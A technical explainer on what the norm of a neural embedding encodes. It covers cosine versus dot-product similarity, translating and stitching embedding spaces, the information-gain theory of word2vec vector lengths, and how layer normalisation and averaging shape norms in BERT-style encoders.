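# What the Length of a Neural Embedding Tells Us, and How Normalisation Affects Translation Between Embedding Spaces

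## Embeddings, norms and the three questions about them

A neural network that sorts images or searches documents first turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding is a point in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions, where inputs with similar meanings usually lie close together. The encoder is the part of the network that produces the embedding, and the decoder is the part that turns it into an output, such as a class label or a reconstructed image. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, writes the network as $F = D \circ E$, where the encoder $E$ runs first and the decoder $D$ second. The network can be split at any layer, so "encoder" means everything before the layer of interest.

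Like any vector, an embedding has a length and a direction. The length, or norm, of $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is

$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}.$$

Dividing $x$ by its norm gives its direction, $\hat{x} = x / \|x\|$, a vector of length one. The norm and direction together determine the embedding, since $x = \|x\|\,\hat{x}$. In a space of 768 dimensions, the norm accounts for one degree of freedom and the direction for the other 767.

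Whether the norm matters depends first of all on how one compares embeddings. The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, which comes to $x \cdot y = \|x\|\,\|y\| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides that by both norms and keeps only $\cos\theta$. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, accordingly treat the dot product as an angular similarity weighted by magnitude. Two dimensions are enough to see the difference. Take the query $q = (5, 0)$ and three candidates:

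| Candidate | Norm | Direction | Dot product with q | Cosine with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 15 | 0.6 |
| b = (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 30 | 0.6 |
| c = (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 20 | 0.8 |

Vectors a and b point the same way, but b is twice as long. Cosine similarity gives them the same score and ranks c above both, while the dot product ranks b first, then c, then a. A search engine that switched from one measure to the other would return a different top result from the same embeddings. Different systems use different measures, which Feng and Watanabe attribute largely to convention. CLIP, which matches images with captions, uses cosine similarity, while the document retriever DPR uses the dot product.

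### Three things that papers call "scale"

Much of the literature discusses norms under the word "scale", which has at least three meanings. The influential paper *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) uses all three. It labels the average norm of each encoder's embeddings "Scale". It also plots a "scale distribution", roughly a bell curve, which shows how the norm varies from input to input within one encoder. And it recommends "standard scaling", which acts on each coordinate separately, using its mean and standard deviation.

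The average norm is the overall scale of a space, a single number for all inputs. *Relative Representations* (2024) uses scale in this sense when it describes the spaces of different networks as usually close to isometric "up to scale", meaning that distances in one space match distances in the other once one space is multiplied by a constant. Multiplying a and b above by ten raises the overall scale tenfold, but b is still twice as long as a. Since the overall scale cannot distinguish one input from another, only the differences in norm between inputs can record something like how common a word is.

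The spread of each coordinate is distinct from both the overall scale and the differences in norm between inputs. The four points (4, 3), (4, −3), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3) all have norm 5, but their standard deviation is 4 along the first axis and 3 along the second. A claim that "scale carries information" could therefore be true of one of these three quantities and false of the other two. Someone who has discarded the norms can restore the overall scale by multiplying every vector by a typical norm, but no single multiplier can restore the differences between inputs.

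### Why anyone translates embeddings, and how

If a network is trained twice on the same data with different random starting weights, the two encoders will assign different coordinates to the same image. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues showed this with autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). The coordinates differed between training runs, but the distances between embeddings stayed approximately the same. In a later demonstration with five runs on handwritten digits, Maiorca projected each space to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the axes of greatest variation. The resulting pictures were nearly identical when each space had its own projection, but badly misaligned when the projection fitted to the first space was applied to the other four.

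A decoder is like that borrowed projection. Maiorca and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from several image encoders, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The classifiers averaged 0.95 accuracy on embeddings from their own encoder but only 0.16 on raw embeddings from other encoders, not far above the 0.10 expected from guessing.

Translation means fitting a map that carries embeddings from one space into another. The most common practical reason to do this is search. A vector database stores an embedding of every document, and a query must be embedded in the same space. *ERA* (2026) notes that changing the query encoder therefore normally requires re-embedding the whole collection. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) avoids this by embedding a sample of documents with both the old and new models, then training a small function to minimise the squared distance between the mapped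 new embedding and the old one. New queries pass through that function and search the old database. Translation can also expose information in stolen embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which moves a database from the space of an unknown model into that of a known one, after which the researchers could infer attributes of the original texts.

Most methods fit the map from anchors, which are inputs whose embeddings are known in both spaces. An anchor can be one picture shown to two image encoders, a sentence and its translation, or a photograph and the article it illustrates. Maiorca and colleagues draw their anchors at random, about as many as the space has dimensions, but random selection can pick too many similar anchors. In an example from *ERA*, 900 of 1,000 documents are near-duplicates on one topic and the other 100 cover distinct topics.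 A random sample of 100 anchors then includes about 90 near-duplicates and reaches only about ten distinct regions of the space. One remedy, from *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026), is to learn each anchor as a weighted average of paired data points instead of picking existing ones. Vec2vec is the exception among these methods because it needs no pairs.

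Stitching is what one does with the translated embeddings: feed them to a decoder that learned its task on another network's embeddings, and leave that decoder as it is. Earlier work trained an extra layer to join the two halves. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues dispensed with it by describing every embedding through its cosine similarities to the anchors, so that both networks shared one set of coordinates, but somebody still had to train a decoder on those coordinates. The 2023 method goes straight from one native space to the other:

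1. Embed the anchors with both encoders, and pad the smaller space with zeros if the dimensions differ.
2. Rescale both sets of anchor embeddings, by standard scaling unless there is a reason to do otherwise.
3. Fit a map between them. The narrowest option is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection, which changes no lengths) and the broadest is affine (any linear map plus a constant shift).
4. Pass a new input through the first encoder, rescale it, apply the map, undo the rescaling with the second network's anchor statistics, and hand the result to the second network's decoder.

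Maiorca and colleagues compare the outcome with the decoder's accuracy on its own encoder's embeddings, which serves as a ceiling, and with its accuracy on untranslated embeddings, which serves as a floor.

The savings can be considerable. Maiorca reports a driving game with four visual variations and four versions of the driving task. Training an agent for each of the sixteen combinations takes 52 hours. Training four agents takes 13, and stitching their encoders and controllers together supplies the other twelve combinations. (This used the shared anchor coordinates, and the stitched agents did noticeably worse on the slow version of the task.)

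### Three questions about the norm

The norm comes into stitching at the rescaling step. If one uses L2 normalisation there, dividing each embedding by its own norm, the differences in length are gone before any map exists. Maiorca and colleagues tried both treatments and concluded from the comparison that text encoders rely more heavily on the information in the norm. In support they cited earlier work in which the norm correlates with how often a word occurs. That short argument contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

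- *Correlation.* Does the norm vary with some property of the input?
- *Usefulness.* Does a task go better with the norm than with the direction alone?
- *Survival.* Do the differences in norm come through translation in a form that the receiving decoder can use?

A fall in stitching accuracy does not by itself answer any of the three questions, because how the norm is treated also changes how well the map fits. In the thesis, Maiorca interprets the same experiments differently and attributes the stronger reliance on the norm specifically to the linear map.

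The gap between correlation and usefulness has a compact statement in information theory. Write $r$ for the norm, $u$ for the direction and $y$ for the property of interest, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(y; r, u) = I(y; u) + I(y; r \mid u).$$

The last term is what the norm adds once the direction is known. Correlation concerns a different quantity, $I(y; r)$, which can be large while the last term is zero. Two words in a vocabulary almost never have exactly the same direction, so the direction identifies the word and every fixed property of it, including its frequency. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that the norm can never add anything. But real decoders have a limited form and limited training data, and may fail to extract all the information in the direction. Whether the norm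 is useful therefore depends on the decoder.

Word frequency can correlate strongly with vector length without the correlation being useful. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) altered a Wikipedia corpus of 482 million words before training word2vec, an early and widely used method for embedding words. They replaced each occurrence of a chosen word, such as "squad", with one of several numbered stand-ins. The first stand-in replaced about half of the occurrences, the second about a quarter, and so on. The stand-ins for a given word therefore appeared in roughly the same contexts and differed only in frequency. The length of their vectors grew roughly linearly with frequency, so the two clearly correlate in word2vec.

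But the direction changed as well, shifting smoothly from the commonest stand-in to the rarest. Wilson and Schakel connect this with an experiment in Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, where a simple classifier received only the direction of a word's vector and had to decide whether the word was rare. With the same version of word2vec it could separate very rare words from all the others. Suppose now that such a classifier gets every word right. The norm may follow frequency as closely as one likes, and deleting it still costs nothing, because there is no error left for it to remove. (For finer grades of frequency the norm might yet help; the result concerns very rare words.)

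Other evidence also indicates that direction carries information about word frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports on embeddings trained on Wikipedia text with the words shuffled, which leaves only frequency to learn. Cosine similarities still depended on frequency, and words with about 10,000 or more occurrences were similar to one another. Since cosine similarity does not depend on length, the effect must lie in the directions. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) finds that in GPT-2, the dot product of each output word embedding with one fixed vector follows word frequency. This is weaker evidence, because the dot product depends on the embedding's norm as well as its angle.

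*Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) measures how much a classifier's performance depends on the norm. Klubička and Kelleher averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence and trained a classifier to sort the sentences into six bands of length. Longer sentences had shorter embeddings (a correlation of −0.38). They then randomised either the directions or the norms and scored the classifier by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.948 with intact embeddings, 0.938 with random norms and 0.548 with random directions. So the norm does carry information about sentence length, but the classifier does almost as well without it. Klubička and Kelleher suspect that even the small drop comes from the noise itself, since a similar drop appears on GloVe tasks where the norm holds no relevant information. Results are much the same for BERT, a text encoder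 whose embedding of a word depends on the sentence around it, when the task is to spot two swapped neighbouring words. The correlation is −0.32, and randomising the norms lowers the score from 0.938 to 0.937.

Being useful doesn't guarantee that the information in a vector's length will survive translation either, even if the length stays the same. In the word2vec experiment, more frequent words had longer vectors. In BERT, frequent words had shorter embeddings, according to a 2021 study by Liang and colleagues cited in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024). An orthogonal map from the first space to the second, with no rescaling beforehand, would preserve every length. A decoder that had learned to treat short vectors as common words would then interpret common words as rare ones.

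Sometimes the source embeddings have little variation in length for a translation to preserve. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two sets of word vectors in one language model, OLMo-1B, early in its training. When the model keeps separate vectors for reading words and for predicting them, nearly all the reading vectors have norms between 0.8 and 1.0, whatever the word's frequency. The norms of the predicting vectors rise with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fall. An orthogonal map from the reading vectors to the predicting ones would preserve the nearly uniform lengths, so it would not reproduce the predicting vectors' variation in length with frequency.

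## Word-vector norms as a measure of information gain

On norms and word frequency, Maiorca and colleagues cited an earlier study of word2vec, *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* by Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022). The paper mainly relates the length of a word's vector to how much information the word gives about its neighbours in a text, and it treats frequency largely as a source of error.

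### Distinctive words have long vectors

By 2015, word2vec users in an online forum were arguing about what a vector's length meant. Some thought it reflected only how often the word occurred, while others thought it also reflected how consistent the word's contexts were. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, looked for evidence in the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers.

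In these abstracts, "june" occurs 73 times, almost always to date a conference or a summer school, and its vector has length 5.95, one of the three longest in the vocabulary. The word "may" is also the name of a month, but most of its 2,229 occurrences are as an auxiliary verb, and its vector has length 2.23. The word "the" occurs 257,866 times, and its vector has length 1.49. According to Schakel and Wilson, each occurrence pulls the vector towards its context during training, and pulls in many different directions average out to a short vector.

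Frequency also had its own effect on vector length. The months other than "may" all occur in similar contexts, but their vectors were longer for more frequent months, starting from 3.83 for the rarest (11 occurrences). Across the whole vocabulary, typical length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell.

Wilson and Schakel could not separate the effects of frequency and context on vector length in an unmodified corpus, so they experimented with artificial stand-ins for words. After varying frequency with the contexts fixed, they varied the contexts with frequency fixed. They replaced a word with seven equally frequent stand-ins and scattered a share of each one's occurrences at random through the corpus, rising from none for the first to all for the seventh. Vector length fell roughly linearly as the random share grew. At a given frequency, then, length measures how distinctive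 a word's contexts are, at least in CBOW, the version of word2vec they trained, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

### Information gain

Oyama and colleagues put a number on "distinctive". Let $p(c)$ be the share of all words in the corpus that are the word $c$, and let $p(c \mid w)$ be the share of $c$ among the words found within a fixed distance of $w$. The information gain of $w$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first:

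$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_c p(c \mid w)\, \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

In a language of four equally common words, a word that appears near all four equally often has an information gain of zero, because seeing it doesn't change which neighbours we expect. If it appears near only two of them, equally often, the gain is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it appears near only one, the gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. In the corpus that Oyama and colleagues used, "the" has a gain of 0.04 and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, has 10.24. Averaged over the corpus, the gain equals the mutual information between a word and its neighbour.

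### From skip-gram to a squared length

The theory concerns skip-gram word2vec with negative sampling. Skip-gram gives each word a word vector $x_w$, which is the one people normally download and use, and a context vector $z_c$, which represents the word when it appears as a neighbour of another word. For every genuine pair of neighbours $(w, c)$ in the text, the training program draws $k$ decoy words at random from a distribution $q(c)$ proportional to $p(c)^{3/4}$. The network is trained to distinguish genuine neighbours from decoys, and it assigns a candidate $c$ the probability $1/(1 + e^{-x_w \cdot z_c})$ of being a genuine neighbour of $w$.

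With one genuine neighbour for every $k$ decoys, the true probability that a given $c$ is genuine is $p(c \mid w) / (p(c \mid w) + k\,q(c))$. A perfectly trained network matches it:

$$\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c \mid w) + k\, q(c)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_w \cdot z_c}}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad p(c \mid w) = k\, q(c)\, e^{x_w \cdot z_c}.$$

The dot product therefore measures, on a log scale, how much commoner $c$ is near $w$ than among the decoys.

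The next step is to let the word vector be any point $x$ in the space, whether or not a word sits there, and to give each point its own distribution over neighbours:

$$p(c \mid x) = q(c)\, e^{x \cdot z_c - \psi(x)}, \qquad \psi(x) = \log \sum_c q(c)\, e^{x \cdot z_c}.$$

The function $\psi$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians know this form as an exponential family, and its properties are standard. The first derivative of $\psi$ at $x$ is the average context vector under $p(\cdot \mid x)$, written $\eta(x)$ here. The second derivative is the covariance matrix of the context vectors, $G(x)$, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The divergence between the distributions at two points is exactly

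$$\mathrm{KL} = (x_1 - x_2) \cdot \eta(x_1) - \psi(x_1) + \psi(x_2).$$

Now expand $\psi(x_2)$ around $x_1$ as a Taylor series and stop after the second-order term. The constant and linear parts cancel, which leaves

$$2\,\mathrm{KL} \approx (x_1 - x_2)^{\top} G\, (x_1 - x_2).$$

So for nearby points the divergence behaves like a squared distance. To get the information gain of $w$, we set $x_1 = x_w$ and choose $x_2$ so that its distribution is that of the whole corpus. Oyama and colleagues assume that such a point exists and call it the zero point, $x_0$. It is generally not the origin, because at $x = 0$ the formula gives the decoy distribution $q$, in which rare words are overrepresented.

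Training never produces $x_0$, so the last step replaces it with the average word vector $\bar{x}$, weighted by word frequency. The idea is that the corpus distribution is itself the frequency-weighted average of the neighbour distributions of all words. The formal proof treats the coordinates of the vectors as independent random quantities and shows that the error, relative to the main term, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. The result is

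$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx (x_w - \bar{x})^{\top} G\, (x_w - \bar{x}) = \big\| G^{1/2} (x_w - \bar{x}) \big\|^2,$$

where $G$ is now the covariance of the context vectors across the corpus.

### The norm in the theorem and the raw norm

The length on the right is that of the downloaded vector after subtracting the mean and multiplying by $G^{1/2}$, not its raw length.

Subtracting the mean moves the origin to the point where an uninformative word's vector would lie. Wilson and Schakel had found that point experimentally by scattering a made-up word, VOID, uniformly through their corpus, so that its neighbours followed the overall distribution of words. Its vector had a length of about 2.5 at every frequency for which they could train it properly. They suggested that shifting the space to put VOID at the origin might improve results on similarity tasks.

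Multiplying by $G^{1/2}$ stretches the space along the directions in which context vectors vary most. Moving a word vector along a direction in which all context vectors have the same coordinate adds the same amount to every dot product, and $\psi$ cancels it, so the predicted neighbours stay the same. Movement counts only where context vectors differ. Suppose that $G$ has entries 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two centred vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same length, but the words they stand for have information gains of 2 and 0.5. The theorem's norm thus depends on the direction of the centred vector as well as on its length. (Oyama and colleagues call the operation "whitening-like". Ordinary whitening uses a set's own covariance to even out its spread, whereas this one takes the covariance from the other set of vectors.)

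The theorem needs this correction because the training objective depends only on dot products. If one doubles every word vector and halves every context vector, all the predictions stay the same but the raw norms double. The predictions also stay the same if one stretches the word vectors along a single axis and compresses the context vectors along it to match. Such changes can alter the raw norm but not the transformed norm. Whether raw norms also follow information gain depends on where training ends up, so only experiment can establish it.

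### The experiments on text8

The main experiment used text8, an English corpus of 17 million words with a vocabulary of 254,000. Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors over 100 passes through the corpus and treated words up to ten positions away on each side as neighbours.

Raw squared norm was close to proportional to information gain, with a straight line accounting for 83% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.831$). Two rival measures did much worse, with $R^2$ of about 0.4. These were the entropy of a word's neighbours, which measures how varied they are, and $-\log p(w)$, which is frequency on a log scale. If length reflected only word frequency, $-\log p(w)$ should have fitted best.

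The line was fitted to the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times, which make up less than 1% of the vocabulary, because the values for rarer words were unstable. The theory is also most likely to hold for these frequent words, since a second-order expansion is accurate only near $x_0$. "Stenella", with a gain of 10.24, is far from $x_0$.

Testing the theorem itself is stricter, because the theorem predicts the slope as well as the straight line. $2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)$ should equal the transformed squared norm, giving a slope of 1. Oyama and colleagues first estimated $x_0$ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and", whose neighbours nearly follow the corpus distribution, and obtained a slope of 0.909. With the mean vector $\bar{x}$ in place of $x_0$, the slope was 1.384. (For raw norms it was 0.048, but that number is meaningless because the overall scale of raw vectors is arbitrary.)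 They count both results as confirmation. The slope of 0.909 is close to the prediction, but 1.384 is nearly 40% too high. Since the two checks differ only in the choice of centre, the mean vector seems to be a rather rough substitute for $x_0$ in 300 dimensions.

Oyama and colleagues separately tested whether information gain matches what people mean by an informative word. Without using embeddings, they ranked the words of a document by frequency times information gain and compared the ranking with keywords chosen by people. This method beat ranking by frequency alone on 10 of 15 datasets. It did well on full articles but poorly on several sets of abstracts, which contain very little text to estimate from.

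### How rare words get inflated values

The same shortage of text affects rare words in a large corpus. If we throw a fair die three times, at most three faces can come up, so the observed distribution differs from the true one by at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. After several thousand throws, the difference is close to zero. A word that occurs once in text8 has 20 neighbours within the window, drawn from a vocabulary of 254,000. Those 20 will look like a highly distinctive context even if the word was placed in the text at random.

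Information gain computed from a corpus rises as word frequency falls, partly because rarer words are often more specialised. The limited size of the corpus adds to this effect, because a word with few occurrences looks more specialised than it is. Word vectors have the same sampling bias, since the network fits the neighbouring words in its training data, including those that occur there by chance.

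Oyama and colleagues estimated the exaggeration by randomly shuffling the words of the corpus ten times and recomputing each word's information gain. No word in shuffled text has a context of its own, so any remaining gain must be sampling error, which was large for rare words. Subtracting the average gain over the ten shuffles from the original gain gives a corrected value.

Correcting the norms in the same way would have meant training new vectors on each shuffled corpus, which they judged would take too much computation. Instead, they grouped words into narrow frequency bands of at least 50 words and subtracted the 3rd percentile of the norms in each band as a baseline. This treats the least informative words in each band as if their neighbours were random. The shortcut is reasonable when a band contains such words, but it subtracts too much when every word in the band is somewhat specialised.

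Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, has since done the retraining, on three shuffled copies of a 500-million-word Wikipedia sample. Quigley was studying the shape of embedding spaces and did not compare the new norms with information gain, but some of the results are relevant. The norms of GloVe vectors trained on shuffled text had a standard deviation equal to 70% of their mean, compared with 12% in a published GloVe model trained on ordinary text. Large differences in norm can therefore arise even when no word has a distinctive context. Skip-gram and GloVe vectors trained on shuffled text also showed a tree-like pattern of distances that Quigley had found among unnormalised vectors. That pattern did not stand out once the vectors were scaled to length one.

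### What the correction does to the predictions

If sampling error hides real informativeness, removing it should make the norm better at predicting a word's class. Proper nouns are a good test because they usually appear in fewer contexts than verbs. Oyama and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each quantity separated 10,561 proper nouns from 4,771 verbs and 2,695 adjectives, all occurring at least ten times in text8.

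| Measure | Against verbs, raw | Against verbs, corrected | Against adjectives, raw | Against adjectives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of neighbours | 0.582 | 0.715 | 0.581 | 0.645 |
| Information gain | 0.651 | 0.826 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Squared norm | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.626 | 0.728 |

Before correction, a rare verb could have as high a value as a name simply because it was rare. The labels are also imperfect. Text8 is all lower case, and the list of proper nouns includes "storm", "miracle" and "comfort". It makes sense that these words came out among the least informative.

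The second task was to look at a pair such as "cat" and "munchkin" (a breed of cat) and say which word is the more general, or in linguistic terms the hypernym. General words fit more contexts, so the rule is to choose the word with the smaller norm or information gain. Here frequency is a nuisance because the general word is usually also the commoner one. Oyama and colleagues therefore scored the two kinds of pair separately, averaging over four datasets:

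| Choose the word with | General word is commoner | General word is rarer | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher frequency | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Lower information gain | 96.5% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Lower squared norm | 94.1% | 24.9% | 59.5% |
| Lower corrected information gain | 65.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Lower corrected squared norm | 75.9% | 61.8% | 68.8% |

Predictions based on the raw norm mostly match those based on word frequency, including when the frequency-based predictions are wrong. The corrected norm gives the right prediction more than half the time in both columns, which frequency alone cannot achieve.

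However, the improvement depends on giving both kinds of pair equal weight. The more general word is also the more common one in 5,503 pairs, and the less common one in only 2,655. Counting each of the 8,158 pairs once gives 71.7% for the raw squared norm, 70.4% for the corrected norm and 67.5% for plain frequency. The correction isolates informativeness, as intended, but the raw norm is slightly better for finding hypernyms.

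### What a correlation with frequency means

In skip-gram vectors, then, norm correlates with frequency partly because rare words do tend to be specialised and partly because of an artefact of finite text. The artefact accounts for a large part of the trend in information gain, especially among the rarest words. The corrected value measures how restricted a word's contexts are. It is related to frequency only because common words tend to have less restricted contexts.

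The relationship between squared norm and information gain also depends on training time. Oyama and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Wikipedia dump of 2.4 billion words. With 100 passes through the text, the relationship looked as it had on text8. With 10 passes it disappeared, and words with fewer than about 100 occurrences had short vectors instead of long ones. They attribute this to incomplete training, since vectors start out small and those of rare words get few updates. Incomplete training would also explain the rise and fall that Schakel and Wilson saw in the physics abstracts. Published vectors usually come from short training runs, but those of common words seem to be unaffected. In two pretrained models, made with only 5 and 2 passes, the linear relationship held among words with at least 10,000 occurrences.

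Incomplete training may also explain why length grows with frequency among Wilson and Schakel's stand-ins. In a perfectly trained skip-gram model, two words with identical neighbours should have the same information gain, and so the same transformed norm, however often each occurs. Their CBOW vectors had evidently not been trained to such an optimum.

Other training methods can reverse the sign of the correlation even in theory. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, model a text as the product of a topic vector $t$, of length one, that drifts slowly through the space. At each moment the probability of a word is proportional to $e^{t \cdot x_w}$. Averaging that over all possible topics gives roughly $e^{\|x_w\|^2 / 2d}$, and therefore

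$$\log p(w) \approx \frac{\|x_w\|^2}{2d} - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is a constant. Here common words have the long vectors. Arora and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia with an objective derived from this model, and found a correlation of 0.75 between squared norm and log frequency.

The two results are compatible, and Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Zipfian Whitening*. In the topic model, only the vector can make a word common, so a common word needs a long vector. In skip-gram, the decoys already approximately follow word frequency (the ¾ power makes the match inexact), so the vector only has to account for how a word's neighbours differ from the background. For a word like "the", they hardly differ. Yokoi and colleagues say the topic model has a uniform prior and skip-gram a Zipfian prior, after Zipf's law, which describes how unequal word frequencies are.

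The same distinction matters when processing vectors after training. Yokoi and colleagues centred and whitened pretrained GloVe vectors in two ways and looked at the 500 most common words. The resulting norms rose with $-\log p(w)$ when they weighted each word by its frequency in computing the mean and covariance, but not when they weighted all words equally. An unweighted mean over a vocabulary mostly reflects rare words, because there are so many of them, and it can be far from the frequency-weighted mean that the theorem requires.

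### Models with a softmax output

Language models also fit the exponential-family form. The last layer of such a model takes the embedding $x$ at a position in the text and computes a score $x \cdot z_c + b_c$ for every word $c$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This is the earlier formula with $e^{b_c}$ in place of $q(c)$, so Oyama and colleagues apply the whole derivation to language models. Here the information gain measures how far the model's prediction at one position departs from the overall distribution of words. The mean is taken over positions in a text, so common words count for more.

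They tested this on 2,000 sentences with four models, taking the embedding with the smallest information gain as the zero point. The relationship is much looser than in word2vec:

| Model | $R^2$, squared distance from the zero point | $R^2$, after the transformation by $G^{1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

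Oyama and colleagues conclude that an approximate linear relationship holds overall. They also report the cosine between the two lists of values, which lies between 0.81 and 0.98. But two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine even when they are unrelated. BERT's transformed norms, for example, have a cosine of 0.898 with information gain but an $R^2$ of 0.003. The relationship as measured by $R^2$ is moderate for RoBERTa and weak for Llama 2. The transformation that the theorem calls for should improve the fit, but it clearly does so only for GPT-2.

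One reason may be that the assumptions are harder to meet. Oyama and colleagues doubted that any embedding in these models yields the overall word distribution, so they used the least informative embedding as a stand-in. When a language model's prediction is confident, most of the probability falls on a few words, far from the overall distribution, where a second-order approximation is poorly justified. The derivation also applies only to the embedding of a single position at the last layer, just before the softmax, so it does not cover the pooled embeddings of whole texts that many encoders produce.

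The argument extends to pairs of images and captions as well. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, apply it to CLIP, where the information gain of an image is the amount by which seeing it changes the distribution of likely captions. CLIP compares embeddings after scaling them to length one, so at first sight there is no norm left to carry anything. But the theorem concerns the centred norm, and for a vector $x$ of length one

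$$\|x - \bar{x}\|^2 = 1 + \|\bar{x}\|^2 - 2\, x \cdot \bar{x},$$

which still varies from image to image, according to the angle between the image's embedding and the mean. The quantity that was a length in word2vec has become a matter of direction. In practice it is a poor guide. Uchiyama and colleagues estimated the information gain of images directly from CLIP's similarity scores, and the squared centred norm had a correlation of only 0.255 with it. For the raw norm, taken before scaling to length one, the correlation was −0.089.

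## Norms in contextual text encoders

Unlike skip-gram, BERT and its successors compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass one vector per token through a stack of layers, where each vector picks up information from the others. To embed a whole text, the encoder usually averages the token vectors or keeps only the vector of a special token, such as the CLS token that BERT puts at the start of every text. The length of the resulting vector depends largely on layer normalisation and averaging, which word2vec lacks.

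### What layer normalisation leaves of the norm

Layer normalisation takes a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, subtracts the mean of those coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned bias $\beta_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)}, \qquad x_i = \gamma_i z_i + \beta_i.$$

(Unlike in standard scaling, the mean and standard deviation here come from the coordinates of a single vector.)

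The coordinates of $z$ have mean zero and variance one, so their squares add up to $d$. In BERT-base, $d = 768$, so $z$ always has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, whatever the token and however long $h$ was. If all the gains were equal and the biases zero, every $x$ would also have the same length.

Differences in length can come back only through the gains and biases. With four coordinates, $z = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $z = (1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$ both have length 2. Gains of (2, 1, 1, 1) and no bias turn these lengths into 2.65 and 3.61, because the second vector has more of its length in the coordinate with the large gain. The new length depends only on where $z$ points. In fact, one can compute it from the direction of $x$ itself. If $u$ is that direction and the biases are zero, then

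$$\|x\| = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i/\gamma_i)^2}}.$$

Biases make the formula longer, but the direction still determines the length except in degenerate cases. So in principle, the norm of a single token vector taken directly from layer normalisation gives no information beyond the direction, though a simple decoder may not be able to compute the norm from the direction.

In practice the lengths vary little. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira) averages the squared length of each token's BERT vectors over all its occurrences in 739,106 sentences from a corpus of books. If the coordinates of $z$ have mean zero and variance one over those occurrences, the average should be $\|\gamma\|^2 + \|\beta\|^2$ for every token. The paper calls this assumption idealised, but it works quite well. In the sixth of BERT-base's twelve layers,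 the mean squared lengths of the 34 tokens it lists range from 441 for "his", which occurs 94,718 times, to 501 for "elli", which occurs 61 times. These correspond to lengths of about 21.0 and 22.4.

The length of a model's vectors depends partly on where the model applies normalisation. BERT and RoBERTa apply it at the end of each layer, whereas GPT-2 applies it before the computations inside a layer. The vectors that pass from one GPT-2 layer to the next can therefore grow, and their lengths increase roughly exponentially with depth.

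### The length of an average

Averaging also changes lengths. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let their variance $V$ be the average squared distance from $\bar{x}$. Expanding the square gives

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 - 2\,\bar{x} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i + \|\bar{x}\|^2 = Q - \|\bar{x}\|^2,$$

where $Q$ is the average squared length. The squared length of the average is therefore $\|\bar{x}\|^2 = Q - V$.

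Two vectors of length one have an average of length 0.87 when the angle between them is 60°, and 0.5 when it is 120°. In both cases $Q = 1$, but the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because the angle is wider.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira apply the identity to all the occurrences of one token. Since layer normalisation keeps $Q$ nearly constant, a token whose vectors vary more from context to context must have a shorter average. "Once" and "winked" illustrate this in the sixth layer of BERT-base:

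| Token | Mean squared length, Q | Squared length of the average | Variance, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |
| winked | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |

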